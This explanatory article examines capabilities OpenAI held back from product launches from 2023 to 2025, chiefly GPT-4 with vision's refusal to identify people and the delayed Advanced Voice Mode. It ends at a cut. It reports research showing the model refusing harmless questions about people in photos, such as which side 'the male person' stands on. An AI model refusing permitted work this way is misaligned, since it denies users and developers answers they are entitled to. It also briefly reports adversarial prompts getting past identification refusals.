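# Capabilities OpenAI held back from its product launches, 2023 to 2025

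## What does it mean to hold back a feature of a model that has shipped?

Feature-level withholding means releasing a model while disabling, delaying or restricting one of its abilities. In May 2024, OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the AI models that run it, announced GPT-4o, which takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text, speech and images. Customers do not always get all of a model's abilities at once. OpenAI withheld features in at least four cases between 2023 and 2025: naming people in photographs, live voice conversation, image output, and developers' access to the model behind deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports with citations.

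Withholding a whole model is a different decision from withholding one feature of a released model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API is the interface through which developers run a model inside their own software.) The scale places each model at one level, but a model with a withheld feature belongs at two. In the summer of 2024, people with free ChatGPT accounts could use GPT-4o's text output, while its image output stayed closed to everyone but OpenAI and its testers. *Beyond Release* (2025) comes closer to describing this situation because it separates release from access and examines who can use which component of a system.

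Withdrawing a feature is a different case, because users have already had it. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's paying subscribers web browsing in May 2023. It switched browsing off on 3 July because, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, users who asked for the full text of a web page could sometimes get it, which the company did not want. OpenAI restored browsing on 27 September. In April 2025 it withdrew an entire update to GPT-4o because the model's answers had become too agreeable.

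*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts what a developer can do after release into five kinds: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Most of these also work before release, so withholding a feature differs from withdrawing one in the evidence available rather than the tools. A company that withdraws a feature can usually point to something that happened, while outsiders judging a decision to withhold one have only the company's tests, the experience of early users and a forecast to go on.

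Withheld features can be hard to distinguish from ordinary refusals. Every model OpenAI ships refuses some requests, such as those for help with a bomb, and calling each refusal a withheld feature would be odd. The term is useful only for a whole kind of task or output that has ordinary uses and that the model could produce if OpenAI allowed it. The refusal to name people in photographs is a borderline case. Technically it is like any other refusal, but in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its safety report on GPT-4 with vision, OpenAI discussed naming people more like a feature, one it hoped someday to offer blind and low-vision people so they could identify others.

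### Where a limit can sit

OpenAI can build a limit into the model itself. GPT-4 with vision first learned to predict the next word from a large body of text and images, then went through post-training, which shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. To teach a refusal, OpenAI trains the model on examples that pair a request with the answer the company wants. In one example, the request is a photo of a person with a question about their personality type, and the answer is a one-line apology. The examples came from red teaming, in which people try to make a system behave harmfully before release, and human reviewers checked them.

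Training of this kind makes refusal very likely but not certain. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. To undo a refusal, the company has to train and test the model again. OpenAI graded refusals as correct in style only when they were short, and users can't tell from a short reply like "I can't help with that" whether the model lacks an ability or has learned not to use it.

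A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or what comes out. OpenAI runs uploaded images through software that reads any text in them and scores it for forbidden content, so that a user cannot get a banned question past the text filters by sending it as a picture. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes an output classifier that compares the voice GPT-4o is producing with the preset voice for that conversation and blocks the audio if the two do not match. The company can loosen, tighten or remove a filter without retraining the model, so it can change this kind of limit much faster than a trained refusal.

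How much users notice varies. Be My Eyes, whose app uses GPT-4 to describe photos for blind and low-vision people, explained in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them. A blurred face gives the limit away, at least to anyone who can see it. A missing sentence in a description does not. (The omissions may have come from the model's training and not from a filter; it is hard to tell from outside, which is rather the point.)

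A blunter method is to leave a type of output switched off, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. According to the company's announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (13 May 2024), one neural network handles text, images and audio and can produce any combination of them. That day OpenAI released only text and image inputs and text outputs. The ability to produce images existed well before customers got it. The announcement included sample pictures of a robot at a typewriter, and in one phase of the testing that ended in June, 65 outside testers worked with versions of the model that produced images.

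Before OpenAI released GPT-4o's native output, meaning images and speech generated by the model itself, ChatGPT users could still make images with DALL·E 3, a separate image model. They could also talk to ChatGPT through a chain of three models that turned speech into text, wrote a reply and read it aloud. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it still had work to do on infrastructure, usability and safety before it could release the remaining outputs. Outsiders can easily see this kind of limit when a company has shown the ability in public. They would have had little reason to suspect that GPT-4o could produce images if OpenAI had never demonstrated this.

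A limit can also depend on the product, even when the model is the same. OpenAI designs ChatGPT's interface and decides which tools the model has there, while developers using the API write their own software around the model and can send it requests automatically and in bulk. At launch, developers got GPT-4o as a text and vision model, and OpenAI planned to open audio and video in the API to "a small group of trusted partners" first. GPT-4.1, by contrast, launched in the API in April 2025 and reached ChatGPT only on 14 May, so a feature's absence from one product is not by itself a sign of caution.

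Within ChatGPT, OpenAI can restrict a feature to certain subscribers or countries. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* reported that Plus and Team subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode, the live conversation feature, in the week of 24 September 2024, but not in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. Such limits are easy to lift because the model doesn't change, and easy to see because the company normally announces them. Users can also get around them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) noted that people in the EU could use the feature before its official release there through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. OpenAI still launches products this way. When it released its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, in September 2026, Pro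 subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not use them.

A company can also hold back a feature by postponing its release. The hold ends on the new date if the company keeps to it, and outsiders can detect the delay only if the company had already named a date. Until the release, the company has to use one of the other methods to keep the feature from users.

All of these limits depend on OpenAI running the model on its own computers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes researcher Toby Shevlane's idea of "structured access", in which the developer offers capabilities through an interface it controls so it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues for starting with a few selected customers on a hosted API, where the developer can update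 or shut down every copy of the system with little disruption. A developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. O'Brien and colleagues consider their restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models.

### Iterative deployment and system cards

OpenAI calls its general policy iterative deployment, which means that it releases in stages and widens access as it learns from use. OpenAI argued in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) that gradual release lets it improve its tools and safeguards and prepares people for more powerful systems.

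GPT-4 with vision is a fair example of the policy. OpenAI finished training it in 2022. From March 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it through Be My Eyes, and the group grew to 16,000 by September. More than a thousand other early users had access over three months. OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August to see how often people used the model to identify someone, get medical advice or break CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), and revised its tests and safeguards accordingly. It began releasing the model to paying customers on 25 September 2023 and planned to give developers access later.

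Under such a policy, almost every feature is missing for someone at some point, so a gap on any given day is weak evidence that OpenAI is withholding something in a sense worth studying. The evidence is stronger when the gap lasts for months or when the company states a condition for closing it.

Most of the detail about these limits comes from system cards, the reports in which OpenAI describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI took the idea from "model cards", which Margaret Mitchell and other researchers proposed in 2019, and from system cards that Meta introduced in 2022. The card for GPT-4o covers the training data, the work of more than 100 outside red teamers, and assessments by two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research. It also has a table that pairs each risk with its safeguard, which is the most useful part for working out what OpenAI held back and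 how.

A system card is still the company's own account, and most of the figures come from internal tests that outsiders cannot rerun. Outsiders also cannot always read the card before the release. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4 with vision on the day the release began. The full card for GPT-4o appeared on 8 August 2024, when the text version had been out for twelve weeks and the first customers had already started using the new voice mode.

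### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI also has rules for deciding whether a model may be released at all. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, covers catastrophic risk, which the company defines as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Its four risk categories are cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help. OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each category.

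For persuasion, the levels compare a model's output with what people can already do:

- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect elections.
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

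OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. The step from medium to high is large, with little defined in between.

OpenAI scores each model's risk before and after safeguards, and the worst category sets the overall score. A model may go into use only if it scores medium or below after safeguards, and may be developed further only if it scores high or below. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can overrule leadership's decisions.

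Both rules apply to whole models, but limiting a model's features can help it pass. OpenAI lists refusals among the possible safeguards and says restricting deployment to trusted parties might be enough to bring a risky model back to medium. A model that scored high on persuasion could then still reach some customers if the company restricted it enough. The rule permitted GPT-4o's release without these limits, since its May 2024 scorecard shows medium for persuasion and low for everything else, both before and after safeguards.

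None of the framework's four categories covers privacy as such, so a decision about naming strangers in photographs falls outside the framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in the April 2025 version.

### The four cases

The periods below start at a feature's first public showing or early access. For voice and image output, that was the GPT-4o announcement on 13 May 2024. The first limited voice release, an "alpha", was reported on 30 July, according to PYMNTS, and voice reached the EU on 22 October, according to The Decoder. GPT-4o's image output reached ChatGPT in March 2025. Deep research appeared in ChatGPT in February 2025, and developers got access to its model through the API in June.

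| Ability | First shown | First released | Form of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming people in photographs (GPT-4 with vision) | March 2023, when early access to image input began | Image input from 25 September 2023, without this ability | Refusals taught in post-training |
| Live voice conversation (Advanced Voice Mode) | 13 May 2024 | Alpha reported 30 July 2024; Plus and Team subscribers from 24 September; EU on 22 October | Output switched off at launch, then limits by subscription and country; preset voices only |
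| Image output in GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | March 2025 | Output switched off |
| Developer access to the deep research model | February 2025, in ChatGPT | June 2025, in the API | ChatGPT only |

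## Why did GPT-4 with vision refuse to say who was in a photograph?

GPT-4 with vision could recognize famous faces, but OpenAI trained it not to name them. The company cited privacy and the risk of inaccurate or biased statements about people. The rule covered celebrities as well as private individuals, whom the model had little chance of identifying anyway. OpenAI settled on this rule while blind people were testing the model, and many of them were asking to hear more about the faces around them.

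### From the first testers to the public

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could already take in images as well as text, but at first most people could only use text. OpenAI gave early access to image input to Be My Eyes, whose app had until then mainly connected blind users with sighted volunteers. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported in July 2023 that Jonathan Mosen, who is blind, was one of the first to try it. In a hotel bathroom, he took one picture and learned which dispenser held shampoo, which conditioner and which shower gel. He also tried it on a social media photo whose caption mentioned only a happy-looking woman with blond hair. From the model's description, he learned that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes.

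Then the app stopped telling Mosen about faces and gave privacy as the reason for obscuring them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, was testing the same image tool in its Bing chatbot, where some users who uploaded pictures got a message that a "privacy blur" was hiding the faces. Both products had a limit on faces at least two months before the general release.

In September, the app went from blurring faces to rejecting every photo with a face in it, according to David Redmond, a user who wrote about the episode that month. By then the testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, and some had heard descriptions of their own children for the first time. Redmond recalled furious arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes.

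Be My Eyes sided with users in a statement on Monday 18 September, and warned that the app might refuse some images altogether while the two companies worked on a solution. It called such failures unintended. The next morning it updated its privacy policy, and shortly afterwards the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened, the reply confirmed that the feature was working and referred him to the statement. Because the block disappeared within a morning, it looks more like a filter in front of the model than a change in the model's training, but this is a guess.

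OpenAI began the general release six days later, on 25 September, and told customers in the launch announcement that it had taken "technical measures" to limit how far ChatGPT could analyze people or make direct statements about them. It also said it wanted users to still be able to talk about an image that happened to have people in it. Be My Eyes users valued this, for example when someone appeared on the television while they were trying to work out the remote control's settings.

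### Three kinds of refusal

The released model had to refuse three kinds of question about a person in an image. The first was about identity, including who someone was and whether two photos showed the same person. The second was about sensitive traits, including age and race. The third asked for an ungrounded inference, OpenAI's term for a conclusion that neither the image nor the text supports, such as which of two people is more dangerous or what job a woman has.

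Refusals to make ungrounded inferences are the easiest to justify, because a photo usually doesn't contain the answer and the model can only guess. When red teamers made early versions choose between options and explain the choice, the explanations often contained stereotypes. When they asked for advice for a woman in a picture, an early version focused on body weight and body positivity. OpenAI described blanket refusal as a conservative approach and hoped the model might later answer questions about people where the risk was low.

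OpenAI tested the model on two public collections of face photos, FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild, and found it could recognize race, gender and age with some skill, and about equally well. The company was checking for a known fault of older face-recognition software, which often worked better for some races than for others. OpenAI still had the model refuse most requests to identify these traits, arguing that a tool that is equally accurate for every group can still harm some groups more than others, depending on where people use it.

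Identifying people is a different problem because even a correct answer can cause harm. A stranger who learns someone's name from a photo can look up where that person works.

OpenAI did not extend these refusals to every privacy risk. The model could also estimate where a photo was taken, and OpenAI acknowledged that this might help someone locate a person who did not want to be found. It noted that the model usually could not place a photo more precisely than the city, and it did not include location in its list of refusals for pictures of people.

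OpenAI used the red-team examples already described to teach the model to refuse ungrounded inferences. The short apology in those examples was harder to teach than the refusal itself. After the training, only half of the refusals took that form, up from 7.5% before. OpenAI said much less about identifying people, reporting only that it could "steer" the model to refuse. Two years later, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) named post-training as a method used against both identification and ungrounded inference in the newer models.

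### What OpenAI measured

There is good evidence that the model could identify people before OpenAI limited it. Microsoft researchers with an early version published *The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a long collection of examples, including several in which it recognized celebrities. They tried to use pictures that were not online or that dated from after April 2023, so that the model could not repeat a caption from its training data. However, they picked the examples to show what was possible, and warned that the same abilities might not work consistently on other samples.

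OpenAI measured the ability in two settings. In one, the model received a photo of a person and had to find that person in one or more other pictures. In the other, it received only one photo, of a prominent celebrity or politician, and had to identify them.

To name a politician in a photo, the model must have learned that politician's face from its training data, but it can match two photos of the same person without any prior knowledge of them, so matching could work on anyone. For example, someone with a snapshot of a stranger could use matching to look for them in a page of staff portraits from a local company. This is presumably why OpenAI's refusals also covered pairs of photos, and matching seems more worrying than naming for ordinary people.

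OpenAI tested the model on public figures using two research collections of celebrity photos, CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild, and a set of pictures of members of the US Congress. For private and "semi-private" people, it used photos of employees. The company reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone and could reduce its accuracy to 0%. The model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences.

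OpenAI's accuracy tests generally asked the model to pick the right answer from five options, so a model that recognized nobody and guessed at random would score about 20%. If the identification test used this format, the model must have scored 0% because it declined to choose, not because it didn't recognize anyone.

The zero result is less impressive for the employees' photos than it looks. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the reporter in July 2023 that the tool could recognize Sam Altman, the chief executive, but nobody else at the company. It could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, so it would have failed to name nearly all of OpenAI's staff even with no limit in place. The result is informative for celebrities and politicians, but for employees it is informative mostly where the test involved matching one photo with another.

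Accuracy also misses wrong names. A test that checks only for correct names counts a wrong one as a success, even though it could harm the person in the photo. If the model refused just over 98% of requests and gave no correct names, up to 2% of its responses were something else, and some of those may have been wrong names. Agarwal had described this problem to Deccan Herald, saying that the model might invent a name for someone borderline famous or mistake one technology executive for another.

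Even a small failure rate adds up across millions of users. A million requests for a name would produce up to 20,000 responses that were not refusals. Such requests were probably common, since a fifth of the prompts OpenAI sampled from early users asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image, in phrases such as "what", "where" or "who is this?"

### What tests like these leave out

A company that writes its own test also chooses how hard the questions are. OpenAI published a single refusal figure for identification in 2023, so outsiders could not tell how the model would respond to someone who was trying to get around the rule. The 2025 card separates ordinary prompts from adversarial ones, and the difference is large:

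| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person, ordinary prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Identifying a person, adversarial prompts | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary prompts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial prompts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

A perfect score is 1. All three models were perfect on ordinary requests to identify someone, but o1's score implies that nearly a quarter of the adversarial requests succeeded. OpenAI's newer model o3 did much better, so the company was clearly still working on the problem. The scores on ordinary requests alone would have suggested that there was nothing left to fix, and the 98% from 2023 may well cover only requests of that kind.

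The 2023 refusal test also doesn't measure whether the model refuses too often. A model that rejected every picture of a person would have scored 100%. Testing for excessive refusals requires asking the model harmless questions about people and counting how many it answers. OpenAI reported no such count for pictures of people in the 2023 card, though it conceded that its refusals in this area were "fairly broad but imperfect".

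The CelebA photos are available to anyone, but the employee photos and the exact prompts belong to OpenAI. Only OpenAI and those it invited had access to the early model that could still name people.

### Privacy, accuracy and what sighted people see

OpenAI explained in its launch announcement that ChatGPT is not always accurate and that systems like it should respect people's privacy. The system card also cites laws on the use of people's faces and the possibility of harmful bias. According to Deccan Herald, publicly releasing the ability to identify people would have gone beyond what American technology companies generally considered acceptable, and could have caused legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need consent to use a person's biometric data. OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about people's gender or emotional state.

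Errors in the pilot supported the worry about accuracy. One tester complained that the model "very confidently" reported an item that was not on a menu. Mosen heard it describe buttons that did not exist on a remote control. Both errors are annoying but easy to discover. If the model misidentified a face, the person asking might never find out, and the person in the photo would have no way to object.

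The privacy argument is weaker than it first appears, at least for the 2023 model. Google already had software that recognized celebrities, and Clearview AI and PimEyes, which search the internet for a given face, were far better at finding ordinary people. A model that could mainly name people with Wikipedia pages would have added little to what a determined person could already do. The argument is stronger if the concern is matching faces, later models that know more of them, or the very large number of people who would have the tool in a chatbot they use every day. Withdrawing the ability after people had come to depend on it would also have been harder than never offering it, as the trouble at Be My Eyes had shown on a small scale.

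Blind testers wanted to know what they themselves looked like, as well as the people they met and the people in social media posts. OpenAI pointed out in the system card that a sighted person can get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester thanked the companies for descriptions of family members, some of whom had died. Mosen thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

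In its statement of 18 September, Be My Eyes insisted that the dispute was about basic description, not identification, which it expected to take longer because of the legal issues. It argued that without descriptions of faces, blind people have trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos, and miss much of what happens in entertainment and media.

The distinction made a compromise possible. OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes app describe people and their faces without identifying them by name. This met most of the testers' request and kept the refusal that OpenAI cared most about. It also gave Be My Eyes users something that OpenAI was limiting for everybody else. The same card listed as an open question whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration, though in practice OpenAI had already begun to give it to them.

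The compromise did not always hold. Redmond once got a person's name from the app without asking for it, and concluded that "it recognises faces," whatever its designers intended. He also asked, as a joke, whether the young man in a photo was a fine specimen, and the app replied that he seemed well-presented and had a pleasant demeanor. The reply was fairly harmless, but calling his demeanor pleasant comes close to judging his character, and it shows how hard it is to describe a face without going further.

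Redmond compared the dispute to guide dogs. Society settled long ago that a blind passenger's right to travel with a dog outweighs a taxi driver's objection to having an animal in the car, but it had not settled whether a blind person's right to an accurate description outweighs the wishes of people who don't want software to analyze their faces. The analogy works well for descriptions but less well for names, because sighted people recognize the people they know, and nobody can look at a crowd and name everyone who has a Wikipedia page. The closest match to ordinary sight would be an app that recognizes the user's own friends from photos the user supplied. OpenAI's rule prohibited that too, because it covered matching one photo with another.

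AI models have continued to describe faces to blind users, and this has brought its own problems. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* discusses a BBC article by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who uses Be My Eyes to assess her own appearance. The concern there is the psychological effect of hearing about one's own face from a model that learned conventional standards of beauty, whereas the earlier concern was that blind users heard too little about faces.

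### The question of public figures

One question OpenAI left open in the 2023 card was whether models should identify public figures, such as the British mathematician Alan Turing, from their images. The refusal covered Turing even though he is about as easy a case as there is. He died in 1954, so he has no private life left to protect, and his portrait hangs in museums and appears on a banknote.

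Agarwal told Deccan Herald that OpenAI was considering a narrower rule like Google's, which let well-known people opt out of its celebrity recognition. She added that the company wanted a two-way conversation with the public and would accept it if people did not want facial recognition at all.

Refusing to identify anyone has practical advantages over making an exception for public figures, at least as a start. An exception would require someone to decide who counts as a public figure, and the model would have to recognize a face before it could determine whether recognizing it was allowed. The model was also most likely to make errors with people who were only slightly famous, and the line between public and private figures would have to be drawn among them. Refusing everyone avoids these problems, but it also means that a student with a photo of a historical figure gets the same reply as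 a stalker with a photo of a neighbor.

### Harmless questions

Within weeks, it became clear how much the broad rule limited the model in ordinary use. In *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the model 20 questions from each of eight collections of image tasks, checked the answers by hand, and compared the results with those of a rival model, Qwen-VL-Chat. GPT-4 with vision did better on seven. The exception was GQA, a set of questions about photographs, where it got 11 right and Qwen-VL-Chat got 15.

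The researchers attributed the poor result to refusals. The model had declined four of the 20 questions, which equals the gap between the two scores. One of the four asked whether a sports player was male or female, which OpenAI's rule plainly covered. Two others asked "Who wears the shorts?" and what "the old lady" was wearing. Neither was about anyone's name, though the word "who" may have been enough to make the first look like a request for one.

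Wu and colleagues then searched GQA for questions containing words about gender, race or age, and counted the refusals:

| Questions with words about | Asked | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 20 | 10 |
| Race | 11 | 4 |
| Age | 25 | 4 |

Eight of the ten refused questions about gender asked directly for someone's gender, and the researchers expected those refusals because of OpenAI's stated policy. The others are harder to explain. The model refused to answer which side of a photo "the male person" was on, but it answered the same kind of question about "the female pedestrian". It also refused to answer whether an old man appeared to be waiting, but it answered whether a picture contained any old people. Refusing such questions protects nobody, because the user has already supplied the trait and is asking about something else.

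These are small samples from a single month, and 4 refusals out of 25 could easily have been 2 or 7 with different questions. The inconsistency is stronger evidence than the rates because it appears in pairs of nearly identical questions. It suggests that training had taught the model to react to certain words when they came with a picture of a person, and only loosely to the purpose of the rule. When the researchers put three worked examples before each question, the model's score on GQA rose from 11 to 16. They credited the model's ability to learn from examples, but part of the gain may have come from fewer refusals.

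Wording unrelated to the picture could also affect whether the model refused. In *Refusal as Silence* (2024), researchers asked the model to classify 630 images of people as male or female, using prompts that involved different personas. When the persona was transgender and the task called for reasoning about gender, the model refused about 26% of the time for pictures of women and 23% for pictures of men, more often than for other personas. Some refusals cited a rule against revealing "the identity or personal details of real people", although the researchers had not asked who the people were.

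The extra refusals were arbitrary, because a user's persona should make no difference to whether the model may discuss a photo. Also, if the rule was to refuse most questions about sensitive traits, including gender, the model broke it in roughly three quarters of cases even for the persona it refused most.

Refusals like these affect developers as well as people chatting. A program that sorts thousands of news photos or writes captions for a website needs an answer for each picture, and developers can't easily plan for refusals that depend on whether the question contains "male" or "female". The refusals also distort research. Wu and colleagues advised caution when comparing GPT-4 with vision against other models, since a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of visual ability.

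### The limit in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI was still training its models to refuse identification in April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini. The task had become harder by then. These models can crop and transform an image and search the web while they work on an answer, so a model that does not know a face might still find the name from a shirt number or a sign in the background. (OpenAI had also extended the idea to recordings by this time, with a refusal to identify speakers by voice.)

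Evidence from outside OpenAI about matching photos is mixed. *MMPB* (2025), a study of personalization, includes cases in which GPT-4o saw a labeled reference photo and then had to say whether the same subject was in another image. It answered "Unknown" instead of yes or no. The accompanying explanation attributes this to safety training that overrides what the model perceives. But the explanation reads like a chatbot's description of itself, and models are unreliable sources on how their developers trained them.

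A user on OpenAI's community forum reported that ChatGPT picked out their photo just after denying that it could recognize faces. *ChatGPT and Facial Recognition* describes how the user showed ChatGPT six photos of themselves, then a group of four, with one new photo of the user and three of people who looked somewhat similar. ChatGPT chose the right photo in both a text chat and a video chat. Random guessing would succeed once in four tries, or once in sixteen for two independent successes, so this evidence is only anecdotal. Still, OpenAI had listed this kind of request among the model's refusals in 2023.

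The limit has since become harder to track in OpenAI's publications. OpenAI described the vision tests for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, as checks on how the model handles forbidden combinations of text and image, without mentioning identification. This omission is weak evidence that the model's behavior changed, since OpenAI may still train the model to refuse even if it no longer reports that test separately.

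The guides for users are no more helpful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, from rotated text to counting objects, but doesn't mention identifying people. The developers' guide, which by October 2026 covered GPT-6 Astra, has a similar list. It discloses a safety restriction, a block on submitting CAPTCHAs, but has no entry for faces and simply tells developers to follow the usage policies. Neither document says that OpenAI has lifted the refusal, so developers have to test the model to find out what it will do with a photo of a senator.

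The usage policies are now the clearest written rules, though they bind the people who use the models and do not describe what the models will refuse. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or carry out real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also may not use biometric data to classify people or infer sensitive attributes, or infer emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. A copy saved in October 2025 already contained the clauses on databases and public spaces. The wording closely follows the practices that the European Union prohibits, which OpenAI lists for its customers in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*.

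These rules are aimed at surveillance, such as building a database or scanning a public square in real time, but most of what GPT-4 with vision refused in 2023 was much more ordinary. Someone might upload one holiday photo and ask who the man at the next table is, which involves neither activity. A general ban on compromising other people's privacy might cover that request, depending on what the person does with the name. Nothing in the policies clearly forbids asking who is in a portrait of Alan Turing.

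OpenAI also says it may exempt approved partners from "certain restrictions" case by case, for example in national security and law enforcement. It does not specify whether those restrictions include the clauses on faces.

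## Why did Advanced Voice Mode arrive later than announced?

OpenAI demonstrated live voice conversation on 13 May 2024 and promised to start giving it to subscribers within weeks. A small group got it on 30 July, about a month later than planned, and most paying customers waited until late September. OpenAI said it needed the extra month mainly to teach the model to refuse certain content and to build infrastructure that could hold conversations with millions of people in real time. It never said how much of the month each task took. There is also some evidence that OpenAI held the demonstration early to get ahead of Google.

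### From three models to one

ChatGPT's older Voice Mode was slow because it ran separate models for transcription, text and speech one after another. OpenAI reported that replies took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 as the text model and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

The transcript also included only the words, so GPT-4 had no information about the user's tone of voice, how many people were talking, or what was going on in the background. The last model in the chain could read text aloud but could not laugh.

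VentureBeat explained that GPT-4o turns audio directly into tokens, the small units of data that a language model reads and writes. It also produces speech directly. Skipping the conversions to and from text cut its average response time to 320 milliseconds, about as long as people take to answer each other and roughly a seventeenth of the wait with GPT-4.

Conversation still went in turns. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explained in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a small model, the turn detector, had to guess when the user had finished before the large model could start. Guessing too early cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel slow.

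The older voice mode handled both the user's words and ChatGPT's answers as text, so OpenAI could use the safety filters it had already built for typed chats. The model that converted the answer to speech could voice only what the text contained. GPT-4o produces speech directly, without a written answer. OpenAI still transcribes the audio and runs a text filter over the transcript, but that filter can't detect a problem in the sound.

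The clearest example is a recording from OpenAI's own testing, published with the system card, in which the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. In a transcript, this would look like a slightly odd reply. Only a check that works on the audio, such as the classifier that compares GPT-4o's voice with the preset one, can catch it.

The refusals that OpenAI had taught the model in text mostly carried over to speech. The company turned its written safety tests into audio, played them to GPT-4o and checked transcripts of the answers. In the PDF of the system card, OpenAI reported that 95% of answers were safe in text and 93% in audio, while the web version gives 99% and 100%. However, a speech synthesizer produced the test questions, and OpenAI conceded that they might not represent real use, which includes background noise, varied tones of voice and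 people talking over each other. Testing also gave some anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable, and OpenAI had just shown that users could interrupt the model.

### The timetable

| Date in 2024 | Step | Days since the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Demonstration; OpenAI releases only text and image features | 0 |
| 25 June | OpenAI postpones the first test from late June by a month | 43 |
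| 30 July | Test begins with a small group of Plus subscribers | 78 |
| 24 September | Release to all Plus and Team subscribers begins, outside much of Europe | 134 |
| 22 October | Release in the European Union | 162 |
| 19 November | Voice begins to reach the ChatGPT website | 190 |
| 12 December | Video and screen sharing begin, again outside much of Europe | 213 |

Some of these dates are better documented than others. OpenAI's release notes confirm 13 May, 19 November and 12 December, and *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024), an OpenAI newsletter for education customers, puts video in the same December week. But the release notes have no entry for the July test, and they skip from 8 August to 19 November, which leaves out the September release. The evidence for those two steps is journalists' reports of the company's posts on X.

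9to5Google (2024) reported the delay the day it was announced, 25 June. A month later Altman posted that the test would start "next week", according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s highly anticipated Advanced Voice could arrive ‘next week’* (2024), and Reuters' *OpenAI starts roll-out of advanced voice mode to some ChatGPT Plus users* (2024) confirms that it began on Tuesday 30 July. The September release date is less exact. PYMNTS puts it in the week of 24 September, while *12 Key ChatGPT Features OpenAI Announced in 2024* gives the 25th. OpenAI spread the release over several days, so many customers got it later than either date. The Decoder gives the October date for the European Union, where the law may have contributed to the delay.

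Only about a month of the wait was a delay against OpenAI's own schedule. On 13 May, OpenAI promised an alpha test within ChatGPT Plus "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2024) reported that Plus users would get the new voice mode in the coming weeks but left out the word "alpha", so some subscribers probably expected more than OpenAI had offered. The company planned to start the test in late June but started it on 30 July. It then kept to its revised plan to reach all Plus subscribers in the fall.

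The rest of the wait until September was the roughly six weeks OpenAI had always planned between the demonstration and the test, plus the eight weeks of the test itself. OpenAI added testers on a rolling basis, and VentureBeat found it unclear how the company chose the first ones. OpenAI does not seem to have given a date for the general release before 25 June, so it is hard to say whether that release was also delayed.

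Video and screen sharing arrived seven months after the demonstration. In June, OpenAI wrote that it was working on them separately, but gave no date or reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* noted that the first release would therefore do less than OpenAI had demonstrated. For example, ChatGPT would not be able to watch someone dance through a phone camera and comment on the moves.

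Video and screen sharing are late again in 2026. In July, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a new generation of voice models. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), they let users interrupt naturally and pause without being cut off. OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice Mode on 11 December 2026, but will keep it running for video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them.

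### Why OpenAI showed the feature in May

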